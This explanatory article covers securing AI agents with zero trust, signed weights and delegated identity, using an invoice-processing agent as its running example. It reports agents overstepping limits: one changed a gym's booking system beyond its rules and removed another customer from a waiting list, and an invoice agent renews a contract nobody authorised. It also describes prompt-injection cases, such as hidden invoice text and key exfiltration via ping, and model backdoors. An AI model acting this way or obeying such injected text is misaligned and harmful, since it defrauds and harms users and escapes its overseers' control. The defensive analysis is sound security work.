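# Securing AI systems with zero trust, provenance records and signed model versions

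## How an AI system differs from other software to defend

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI models, the data behind them and the programs built on them against theft, tampering and misuse. Most of its methods are older than the systems they now protect. Zero trust, a design that checks every request wherever it comes from, began in corporate networks. Digital signatures and provenance records, which state where a file came from and how it was made, were already used to distribute ordinary software. Organisations now apply all of these methods to AI models, and some work without change while others fit badly.

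There is a strong case for defending AI systems much like other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems", which run on hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the usual threats. However, established security principles don't always fit AI agents well. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues tried to apply them in their survey, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), and recorded where they ran into difficulty.

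### An example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company wants its staff to spend less time on suppliers' invoices. It downloads a large language model that is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for others to run. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. The model takes in text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and repeatedly computes a likely next token until it has produced an answer. The company then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the company's past invoices, which produces a new set of weights better suited to the job.

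The company serves this model at an inference endpoint, the network address where a model receives requests and returns answers. It builds an agent on top of the endpoint. An agent is a program in which the model chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person or organisation. It acts through tools, which are functions or outside services it can call. The invoice agent has one tool that reads the accounts mailbox, one that queries the supplier database, and one that prepares payments.

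A fraudster could send this company an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details before paying. If the agent complies, the fraudster has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The downloaded model may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the model might approve any invoice with a certain reference number but pass every test that doesn't include that number.

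The company can detect tampering by computing a hash of the weights file and comparing it with the value the developer published. A hash is a short fixed-length value that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The developer can also use a private key to create a digital signature for the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and that it has not changed since. Neither check would find a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it.

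### What conventional controls assume

The company already has ordinary security controls, each of which rests on an assumption. Its network perimeter, made up of firewalls and private networks, is designed for attackers who are outside and have to break in. Access control gives each user and program a list of permitted actions, so somebody has to know beforehand which actions a job needs. Patching works if a flaw has a place in the code and new code in that place removes it. Code signing, the use of digital signatures on programs, shows that a copy is unaltered. The copy then deserves as much trust as its publisher, provided the publisher knows what the program does. Logging records who did what, on the assumption that an investigator can use the record to work out what went wrong.

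According to *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026), these all assume that defenders can model a system's behaviour in advance and constrain it with predefined policies. The argument for treating AI systems differently is that they weaken this assumption in several ways.

| | Conventional software | AI model or agent | Control most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data | Processor, database or interpreter can separate them | One stream of tokens | Network perimeter |
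| Behaviour | Set out in code that an engineer can read and correct | Spread across billions of weights | Patching, code signing |
| Range of tasks | Fixed by the developer | Set by each request | Access control |
| New versions | Built from source code | Derived by further training or conversion | Code signing |
| Use of authority | Laid down in code | Worked out by the model during the task | Access control, logging |

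Ordinary software shares most of these traits to some degree, so the contrast is less clean than a table makes it look.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The invoice agent's standing instructions and the text of each invoice reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. An attacker can therefore target the agent by emailing the company an invoice that contains instructions, without needing a password or a hole in the firewall.

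Other software has also mixed data with instructions for decades. A word-processor document can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. A buffer overflow can place machine code in memory meant for data. But in all these cases the system has a distinction between data and instructions that engineers can enforce. An administrator can disable macros and still read the document. A parameterised query makes the database treat the form's contents as a value, whatever they are. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which blocks the simplest overflow attacks, although more elaborate ones still work. David C thinks it is quite possible that prompt injection will never have such a fix.

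Complete separation may also not be desirable. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents have to pick up new instructions while they work. For example, a tool's documentation is supposed to change how the agent behaves. They compare this with web browsers, which routinely load scripts from outside parties. A browser can identify the address each script came from and confines the script to a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access. Inside a language model, the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and the available confinement is at best probabilistic.

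Separating instructions from data would not stop some attacks. An invoice with the wrong account number contains no instruction, but the agent will still pay that account because its job is to use the invoice's details. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an exploit in which the agent never followed a planted instruction, and he calls it a "confused environment attack" instead of prompt injection.

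Models have become much harder to hijack. *Your AI agent can be compromised*, by the security firm Gray Swan, describes a competition in which attackers made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model. Anthropic's later results for Claude Opus 5 are far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a broader Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures matter a good deal for everyday risk, but they are less reassuring for a mailbox to which a fraudster can send any number of invoices. Christodorescu and colleagues make the general point that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which a check fails, even if it works 99% of the time.

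### Behaviour stored as numbers

A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and no part of it is a readable rule, such as one for handling invoices. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, contrasts this with a microservice, a small program that forms one part of a larger cloud application. A microservice's logic is deterministic code that is fixed when its developers compile it and is separate from the data it handles. A language model can return different answers to the same prompt because the software running it usually picks each token partly at random.

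Most companies run commercial programs as machine code and have never seen the source. But the vendor has the source, and a skilled analyst can take the machine code apart and find the instruction that deletes a file. When the vendor corrects a fault, engineers can test the specific part of the code that changed. Further training of a model changes many weights at once, and its effect shows up as a lower rate of bad behaviour in tests.

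Mathematical proof helps in limited cases. Researchers have spent a decade on methods that either prove a property of a neural network or search for a counterexample. One such property is that a classifier's answer stays the same under small disturbances of the input. Christodorescu and colleagues consider agents substantially harder to verify, because outside tools return results the developer does not control, those results feed into later steps, and much of the exchange takes place in natural language.

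Code signing guarantees less for model weights than for other software. A valid signature on downloaded weights still identifies the signer and shows that the weights have not changed since they were signed. However, it does not show that the signer understands their contents, because planting harmful examples in training data, known as data poisoning, can introduce a backdoor without the developer's knowledge.

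### One model, many programs

A developer builds a conventional phone app for a fixed purpose and selects the permissions it needs from a list that Android provides. A reviewer can then compare those permissions with the app's code and judge whether they follow least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its job requires.

A language model has no such code to consult. The same weights can draft a letter, query a database or move money, depending on the request, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe the model as representing all possible programs at once. Their example is a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Then the user asks for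 a summary of the issue. The permissions should change, but the agent's working text now contains whatever strangers have written on the page, and that text could influence any new policy derived from it. Clearing the working text would be safe but would discard what the agent has learned.

A command shell is as general as an AI agent, and nobody can tell from its code which permissions it will need either, but an administrator can read a script before the shell runs it. Some agent designs, such as the research systems CaMeL and FIDES, recover part of this advantage. The agent first generates code for the task, and conventional analysis can then trace where data would go.

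The invoice agent is easier to restrict than the general argument suggests because its job is narrow. The company can base the agent's permissions on the job description: access to one mailbox, read access to the supplier database, and the power to prepare payments but not release them. Restricting the agent becomes difficult again if it operates the bank's website with clicks and keystrokes, because a limit on the payment amount can't be applied to an individual click. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, addresses this by checking the web requests the clicks produce.

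### Large files and frequent new versions

A new version of a model is harder to review than a change to ordinary code. When a programmer changes ten lines of code, a colleague can read those ten lines. Fine-tuning may alter every weight in the invoice model, and a list of the differences would be as long as the model and no easier to interpret. Size and constant change do not set models apart on their own, since packaged applications can also run to gigabytes and software teams rebuild their programs daily.

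The hash changes completely whether the new model behaves almost identically or has acquired a backdoor, so it cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. The company may then store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or convert them to another format. Each step creates a new artefact, meaning any file or set of files that makes up a model or dataset, and the original developer's signature does not cover any of these new artefacts. Some open-source projects let users rebuild a program from source and compare the result with the published copy. The invoice company cannot do this with its base model because it lacks the training data and computing power.

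### Authority that belongs to someone else

The invoice agent uses powers the company gave to its accounts department. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits that access, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

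Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to use its privileges. Conventional software has this problem too. For example, a web application that queries a database for its visitors may fetch records that a visitor has no right to see. According to David C, developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit the likelihood and the damage instead.

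Harm can also occur without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved this way of getting one.

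Conventional access control handles such cases poorly because it mainly checks who is acting and whether that identity has permission. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* observes that an agent authorized to open a database may still retrieve more than the task needs or pass the contents to an unsuitable tool. Incidents are also harder to investigate. The six agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that long reasoning records fill the logs with repetitive material.

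### Controls that carry over unchanged

Many conventional security measures do not depend on how a model works. The server behind the inference endpoint needs patches like any other server. Encryption, backups and protected administrator accounts work the same way, and a hash or signature verifies a weights file just as it verifies a program. The measures that the six agencies want in place before an organisation deploys agents include least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, rate limits, secure development practices and tested incident response plans.

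The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach. Its draft on predictive AI (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline of NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adds guidance to it. For all eleven sample controls in the draft's summary table, NIST keeps the wording of the requirement and expands the accompanying discussion. It also adjusts a parameter, but only for vulnerability scanning. The draft is limited evidence about agents because it deals with models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. Overlays for agents are still to come, according to the October 2026 page for the project, now named *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

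Eleven attacks on real products, analysed by Christodorescu and colleagues, suggest that familiar security measures also help with agents. In one, an injected prompt made Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph, edit its own settings file and add commands to the list it could run automatically. Write protection that the agent could not remove would have blocked this route. In another, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for the network utility ping. An injected prompt made the agent use ping to send out secret keys. Restricting the addresses it could contact would have prevented this. The researchers conclude that traditional security principles can stop many attacks on agents, but that some classes of attack need new solutions.

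Several of the same researchers later proposed a general rule in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that a system should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program, and enforce security outside it. Many existing agents do not follow this rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that agents modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, keep the model, tools, memory and file access in one trust domain. In an example from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), an add-on that needs a single configuration file can therefore gain access to every file the agent can reach. For the invoice agent, the rule means that a payment limit belongs in the payment tool's code. If the limit were only in the prompt, the model would receive it in the same stream of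 tokens as the fraudster's invoice.

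## What zero trust means when the requester is an agent

To enforce a limit outside the model, a component must receive each of the agent's requests and decide whether to allow it. Zero trust, which checks each request against identity, policy and current conditions, is a widely recommended design. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST SP 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request on a network that the organisation regards as compromised.

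### From network perimeters to single requests

Under perimeter security, a company checks people when they enter the internal network and then gives them broad access to its resources. An attacker who gets past the firewall can move from machine to machine with little resistance. Cloud services, remote work and personal devices weakened this arrangement further by putting many users and systems outside the perimeter.

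In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group that campaigned on corporate security, publicised the idea of limiting the trust that comes from network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, and published his model in 2010. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduced a guide for companies deploying agents. The guide traces the concept to Stephen Paul Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on it, *Zero Trust for AI Agents*. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review, places Marsh in the history of computational trust instead, and points out that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised least privilege in 1975. The review's account fits the NIST publication better, because NIST's history includes the Jericho Forum and Kindervag but not Marsh.

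Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a request from its own network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the requester's identity, the state of its machine and other attributes such as the time or unusual behaviour.
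5. The organisation monitors the security of all its machines and software, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It authenticates and authorises before allowing access, and may do so again during a session.
7. It collects as much information as possible about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

They describe these tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The tenets don't cover anonymous members of the public, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on them. This exclusion is important for the invoice agent because anyone can send an invoice to the accounts mailbox, even though the company can check the agent whenever it opens that mailbox.

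### A payment request, step by step

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. Suppose the invoice agent has read a $4,000 invoice and the model produces a call to the payment tool.

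1. The program that runs the agent sends the call with a workload identity, a short-lived cryptographic credential that identifies the running program.
2. An enforcement point in front of the payment service holds the call and forwards the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine gathers information. The identity system supplies the agent's role and permissions, and monitoring software reports whether its server has current patches and only approved programs. The payment service's rules require a registered supplier and an amount below $5,000. Activity logs show how many payments the agent has prepared today, and a threat intelligence feed lists newly reported attacks.
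4. The engine weighs these inputs using a procedure that NIST calls a trust algorithm. It approves the request and logs the decision.
5. The policy administrator issues a credential for the session and instructs the enforcement point to open the connection.
6. The payment service prepares the payment, and the connection closes.

If the agent then needs the supplier's address, it has to make a new request to the supplier database, because permission to use one resource doesn't extend to another.

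The location of the enforcement point determines how much it can control. Rose and colleagues call the area behind it an implicit trust zone and recommend keeping it as small as possible. They compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint counts as trusted. If the company put one enforcement point in front of its entire accounts system, the agent could use every function inside after a single check. A separate enforcement point for payments would check the agent's payment requests separately.

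The timing of checks is also a bigger problem with agents. Rose and colleagues accept a check made "sometime recently", which is reasonable for an employee who makes a few transactions in a session. An agent can carry out hundreds of actions in the same time, and an invoice it reads halfway through may affect all the later ones. Anthropic's guide includes fresh authorisation at every action only in its highest tier, according to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by Pomerium, which sells access-control software.

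### What the company still has to trust

Under zero trust, the company still has to trust its identity provider, the service that issues credentials, because anyone who controls that service could create a second agent with the same powers. It also has to trust the policy engine, because anyone who can edit the rules can approve any payment, and whoever holds the private keys that sign credentials, because a thief with a key could forge credentials that pass every check. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero trust architecture.

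The company also still places some trust in its software suppliers. Pomerium reports that Anthropic's guide recommends automatically installing signed updates from trusted suppliers wherever the company can tolerate an outage from a bad update, because waiting for manual approval gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw. The company's security then also depends on the supplier's signing key staying secret.

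The company can guard a few components closely instead of relying on every machine in its network. But a failure in one of those components can affect everything that component controls.

Building the decision point from language models adds another risk. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) builds a policy engine from nine AI agents. One agent coordinates the others. Three core agents assess identity, certificates and threats, and a denial from any of them ends the process. If all three approve, five supporting agents score factors such as compliance and recent activity. The system combines the assessments, weighted by each agent's confidence, into a trust score and compares it with a threshold for the relevant part of the network.

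In a testbed, the system reached 95.0% accuracy, so about one decision in twenty was wrong. Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent could at worst deny legitimate access and never grant unauthorised access on its own. Their argument is more convincing for the eight agents that give assessments than for the coordinating agent, which chooses which of them to consult and returns the final decision. A conventional policy engine can also contain mistakes, but an engineer can read and correct its rules.

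### The argument for applying zero trust to agents

The argument has four premises, and some of them suit agents better than others.

The premise that location is no evidence of good intent applies more strongly to agents than to employees, because an agent on the company's own server may be acting on an email from a stranger. Rose and colleagues do allow policies to consider location, for example by refusing requests from overseas addresses, but a familiar location is not enough to approve a request.

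Zero trust also assumes that the organisation can check every request. This works well when agents act through tools, because each tool call is a structured message that passes through ordinary software. However, agents must not be able to bypass the check, for example through a service that accepts calls from any program on the network. The policy also has to cover whatever distinguishes a harmful request from a legitimate one. If a fraudulent payment differs only in its account number and the policy doesn't cover account numbers, the check will not catch it.

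Zero trust also assumes that the organisation can keep access to a minimum. The invoice agent's narrow job makes this fairly easy, but permissions that are modest on their own can be dangerous together. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives the example of an agent that can read a customer database and send emails. The agent may need both permissions for its work, but a prompt injection could make it email customer records to an attacker.

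The remaining premise is that an attacker has already compromised part of the system. Rose and colleagues apply this to the network, and with agents it makes sense to apply it to the model too. Anthropic's guide, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, calls language models "inherently somewhat insecure", so the company has to plan for a successful prompt injection.

This kind of planning starts with the blast radius, the damage that a compromised component could cause. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The invoice agent can prepare payments but not release them, so its maximum completed effect for payments is an entry waiting for approval. When an agent can read confidential data, however, the disclosure may be complete as soon as the agent sends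 the data somewhere, and nobody can undo it.

If all four premises hold, the company has good reason to check each request, grant little access and limit the damage any one component can do. Even then, a request that passes the checks may not be one the company wants.

### The main objection: an authorised agent can still do the wrong thing

Suppose the $4,000 invoice came from a fraudster and contained hidden text that made the agent substitute a new account number. The six steps would run as before, because the agent has a valid credential, its server has current patches, the supplier is registered and the amount is below the limit. These checks don't establish that the payment itself is legitimate. The inputs to NIST's trust algorithm can include past behaviour, which may reveal an unusual pattern, but they don't include what the agent has just read or why it is requesting the payment.

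Anthropic accepts that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions. The essay *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* describes the controls in Anthropic's guide as a mature baseline worth preserving, but its subtitle calls the agents "Authenticated, Sandboxed, and Still Dangerous".

The objection applies even without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so invoice processing can continue. The agent may be allowed to pay this vendor this amount, but the company never authorised it to enter a new contract. A human employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask, while conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals.

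*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that Anthropic used to help staff respond to incidents. The agent could read production logs, use Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before a human arrived. It then messaged another agent on Slack that could write code and asked it for a fix.

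The agent stayed within its permissions but used them in a way its designers had not anticipated. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, so the case also supports the view that external limits can contain unexpected behaviour. The case would have been more worrying if the second agent could have installed the fix itself.

Human employees pose the same problem in a milder form, since fraudsters can deceive them and they can misuse their access. Clinton compares a misaligned agent to an insider attack for this reason. Zero trust has never fully protected companies against insiders, so its incomplete protection against agents isn't a good reason to reject it. The objection does show that a company needs to control what an agent does with its access.

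### Checking the request as well as the requester

The company's policy can also check facts about the transaction. Google built a demonstration agent for customer refunds and considered an attacker who asks it to refund $10,000 on a $149 order. A refund tool that compares the amount with the original order would reject this, whatever the model's output. The invoice company could reject any payment whose account number differs from the one in its supplier database, provided the agent cannot change that database.

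Such checks need a reliable record to compare the request with. The account check would not detect an invoice from a registered supplier for goods that never arrived. Comparing the invoice with purchase orders and delivery records might detect it, if the company keeps them. OpenAI proposes a more general approach in which each task has a token recording its permitted purpose and scope. The agent exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials as it works, and needs a new grant for anything sensitive outside the task. The subscription renewal would then require approval. But somebody still has to describe the task precisely enough for software to recognise which actions fall outside it.

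### Least agency

Least privilege limits what an agent can access. Least agency also limits what it may do with that access, how often and how independently. The term "least agency" comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

Writers use it in different ways. The jc-aiwiki notes define it by what each tool can do, how often and where. Resilient Cyber emphasises autonomy, and Clinton recommends granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". Pomerium's version gives an agent only the permissions its function needs, when it needs them, which is hard to distinguish from least privilege. The idea is most useful when it includes frequency and autonomy, because least privilege already covers much of the rest.

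For the invoice agent, least agency might mean a database tool that accepts a supplier number and returns one record, instead of accepting any SQL query. The payment tool could prepare at most 20 payments a day and require a person to confirm any change of bank details. Clinton suggests removing actions from the agent's list of tools, so that an assistant can draft an email but cannot send it. The main advantage of these measures over prompt injection filters is that they don't require the company to detect an injection.

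Human confirmation is less dependable than it sounds. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Some of those approvals were no doubt correct, so the figure is not an error rate, but it suggests that a company should reserve confirmation for rare decisions with serious consequences. A clerk who has to approve every database query will probably not look closely at a request involving a new bank account.

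### Does a control make an attack impossible or only tedious?

Anthropic's guide suggests choosing among such measures by whether they make an attack impossible or only tedious. According to jc-aiwiki, the guide counts rate limits, unusual network ports and login codes sent by text message as controls that only add friction. An AI attacker can overcome friction because it can keep trying for a long time and each attempt costs almost nothing. The guide prefers cryptographic identity, hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path.

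The test is useful for identifying controls that only ever relied on attackers giving up. Applied strictly, though, it would exclude some of the guide's own choices, such as expiring tokens, which a thief can still use before they expire. The test also fits poorly with least agency, which includes a limit on how often an agent may act. Resilient Cyber lists such rate limits among the hard boundaries that an agent cannot override.

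Separating rate limits on attempts from rate limits on effects resolves part of the disagreement. If each malicious invoice independently has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. An attacker who can send 1,000 such invoices is almost certain to succeed. If the company accepts only five a day from an unknown sender, the chance is about 5% on the first day and reaches 50% after two weeks. The limit only delays the attacker, who may also learn from failures or use several addresses.

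If an agent is limited to 20 payments a day of at most $5,000 each, it cannot prepare more than $100,000 of fraudulent payments in a day, even if an attacker controls it completely. The limit therefore passes Anthropic's test for losses above that amount.

Friction can also make an attack unprofitable. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that attackers have to pay for the tokens their AI agents use. If an attempt costs five cents and succeeds once in a hundred times, the average cost of a success is $5, which is too little to discourage someone hoping to steal $4,000. If it succeeds once in 100,000 times, the cost rises to $5,000. The review nevertheless accepts Anthropic's assumption as probably "true enough" for now. The assumption applies least to attackers looking for many small profits, and more to a state or a criminal group with a valuable target.

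A company that assumes part of its system is compromised needs a way to find out which part, so detection matters even though it fails the test of making an attack impossible. Pomerium reports that Anthropic's guide also recommends measuring dwell time, the interval between an anomaly and a human noticing it, and the share of alerts that anyone investigates. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that agents require a response within minutes. The five-invoice limit only delays the fraud unless staff notice the failed attempts in the first few days and block the sender.

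### The guidance of 2026

Governments and AI companies published several sets of recommendations in 2026. On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, released before a security conference in March, applied three zero trust principles to AI: verify explicitly, apply least privilege and assume breach.

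| Guidance | Form | Notable recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May | Government advice | Use existing risk frameworks, avoid broad access and consider alternatives to agents |
| Anthropic, May | Three tiers of controls and an eight-phase workflow | Cryptographic identities, permissions for each task and protection of agents' memory |
| Microsoft, March | Workshop, reference architecture and assessment tools | Apply zero trust from data collection and training through to agents' behaviour |
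| OpenAI, August | Five principles and a checklist | Limit authority to the task and prevent untrusted text from authorising serious actions |
| NIST, in preparation | Additions to its catalogue of security controls | Separate overlays planned for single agents and for several agents working together |

The joint guidance is the most cautious about using agents. It asks organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including reducing or eliminating low-value processes. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, adds that organisations should deploy agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. Following this advice, the invoice company might first ask whether a fixed program could process invoices that arrive in a standard format. Such a program could still pay a false invoice, but instructions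 hidden in the text would not affect it.

Anthropic's guide is more specific about technical controls. According to Pomerium, even the guide's lowest tier requires cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens, and static API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) count as a known gap. At this level, the company assigns permissions by role and denies everything else by default. At the middle tier, permissions also depend on circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data. The highest tier adds identities rooted in hardware.

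Sources name the tiers differently. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes a sentence from the guide that uses those names. Resilient Cyber also refers to an Enterprise tier below Advanced. A supplier that claims to meet the "Advanced" tier could mean the middle level or the highest, so a customer should ask which controls the supplier has in place.

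Microsoft covers the widest range of systems. Its workshop now includes 700 security controls in 116 groups, although these cover its whole zero trust programme, not only AI. Microsoft also announced an automated assessment of AI controls for summer 2026. OpenAI addresses the main objection to zero trust most directly, since its principles separate permission to use a system from permission to take a particular action there.

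NIST has provided the least on agents so far. Until its agent overlays appear, organisations that base their security on NIST's catalogue have to work out for themselves how the controls apply to an agent.

### Old principles and unfinished work

Several critics find little new in this guidance. Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, considers Anthropic's framework a good start but not a realistic plan, and says it applies methods designed for slower, simpler and more predictable systems. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* is more favourable to the old principles and argues that a sound strategy should be able to absorb new technology. It treats least agency as an extension of least privilege and calls the guide's security content competent, but objects that the guide cites no sources. Microsoft also acknowledges that its principles are not new.

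Rosenquist's point about predictability is a more serious objection to using the principles than their age, which is a weak one. A policy written for one pattern of behaviour may not suit an agent that starts behaving differently, as Anthropic's incident agent did after its model changed.

One practical difficulty, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, is that most organisations have not finished applying zero trust to people. It places most of them between Traditional and Initial, the lowest two of the four stages in CISA's maturity model. This is the judgement of a practitioner with long experience in US government security, who gives no survey figures. The obstacles he describes include competing priorities within organisations, networks without internal divisions, and old systems that cannot support modern identity checks.

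Government deadlines for zero trust can give a misleading impression of progress, because the requirements behind them do not amount to a mature deployment. Anthropic's guide refers to a requirement for all US federal agencies to adopt zero trust by 2027, but *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that the 2027 deadline covers 91 specific activities in the Department of Defense, and that civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024.

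A company can apply zero trust to one agent before extending it everywhere. Rose and colleagues recommend introducing it one use case at a time, and expect most organisations to combine it with perimeter defences. The invoice company could begin with enforcement points for the agent's three tools. It would also need to stop the agent's server from connecting to other internal services. Otherwise, the agent could reach the same records without a check through an old accounts program that accepts every caller on the network.

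## Identity and delegation: which agent is acting, and for whom

An enforcement point can apply a rule about the invoice agent only if it can tell which requests come from the invoice agent. The workload identity in the payment example settles that much, but it gives no sign of whether the agent is working for a particular clerk or what the clerk wanted. Discussions of agent identity often run together four questions:

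1. Which program is making the request?
2. Who runs that program?
3. For whom is it acting?
4. What did that person ask it to do?

Suppose Priya, a clerk in the accounts department, asks the invoice agent to process invoice 4417 from supplier 208. The program is the invoice agent, the company runs it, it acts for Priya, and the request covers one invoice. A genuine credential may establish only one of these four facts.

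### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Many companies connect an agent to a service with an API key because it is the quickest way to get the agent working. If the invoice agent, a reporting script and a contractor's test program all use the same key, the supplier database cannot tell them apart. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on agent identity, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can call the service. At best, the key shows which customer account it belongs to.

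Priya could instead give the agent her own password. The database log would then record everything the agent did under Priya's name. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes how investigators then can't tell whether the employee acted, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The agent would also gain all of Priya's access, including access unrelated to invoices. Sometimes an agent gets a password by asking the user for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to request further input from the user, but its specification warns developers not to use this for sensitive information.

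| Credential | Which program? | Who runs it? | For whom? | Asked to do what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | No | At best, the account holder | No | No |
| Borrowed user login | No | No | Names the user, who may not have acted | No |
| Workload identity | Yes | Yes, the organisation | No | No |
| Token naming user and agent | Yes | Usually, through the issuer | Yes | Only the permitted scope |

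### Issuing a workload identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for naming programs and giving them credentials. SPIRE is software that implements it. The invoice agent would get its identity as follows:

1. An administrator registers the name "invoice-agent" with the company's identity service and lists the properties a program must have to receive it, such as a particular software package running on the accounts servers.
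2. A helper program on each server proves to the identity service which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the invoice agent starts, it asks the helper for a credential without presenting a password. The helper gets the program's details from the operating system and compares them with the registration.
4. If they match, the helper creates a pair of keys, and the identity service signs a certificate that ties the public key to the name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

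The agent then connects to the payment service through mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity by presenting certificates and showing that they hold the matching private keys. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server proves its identity.

This removes the need to store a long-lived secret in the agent's settings, where NIST says such secrets are often unprotected. But the check depends on how precisely the administrator registers the agent. If the registration covers every program that runs under the "accounts" user account, the reporting script can also obtain the invoice agent's name. The certificate is also the same whether the agent works for Priya or for the finance director, so the payment service needs other information to determine whose permissions apply.

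### Naming both the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues an access token, and a service accepts the token after checking who signed it and what it permits. The token's subject field identifies the person whose authority it carries, its audience is the service that may accept it, its scope lists the permitted actions, and its expiry is when it stops working.

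The standards document RFC 8693 defines token exchange, which adds a field for the actor, the program using the subject's authority. The invoice agent sends the authorisation server a token representing Priya and a credential of its own, and names the service it needs to reach and the scope it needs. If its policy allows the combination, the server returns a new token with Priya as subject and the agent as actor.

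RFC 8693 also allows a server to leave the actor out of the token. The standard calls this impersonation, and the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from Priya. A supplier that advertises "token exchange" may therefore offer something close to a borrowed login that expires, so a customer should ask whether the tokens identify the agent.

Large cloud providers already offer tools for this. Amazon Web Services, for example, documents a function that adds the user's details to an agent's token, so that downstream services can apply the user's permissions without the agent ever holding the user's credentials.

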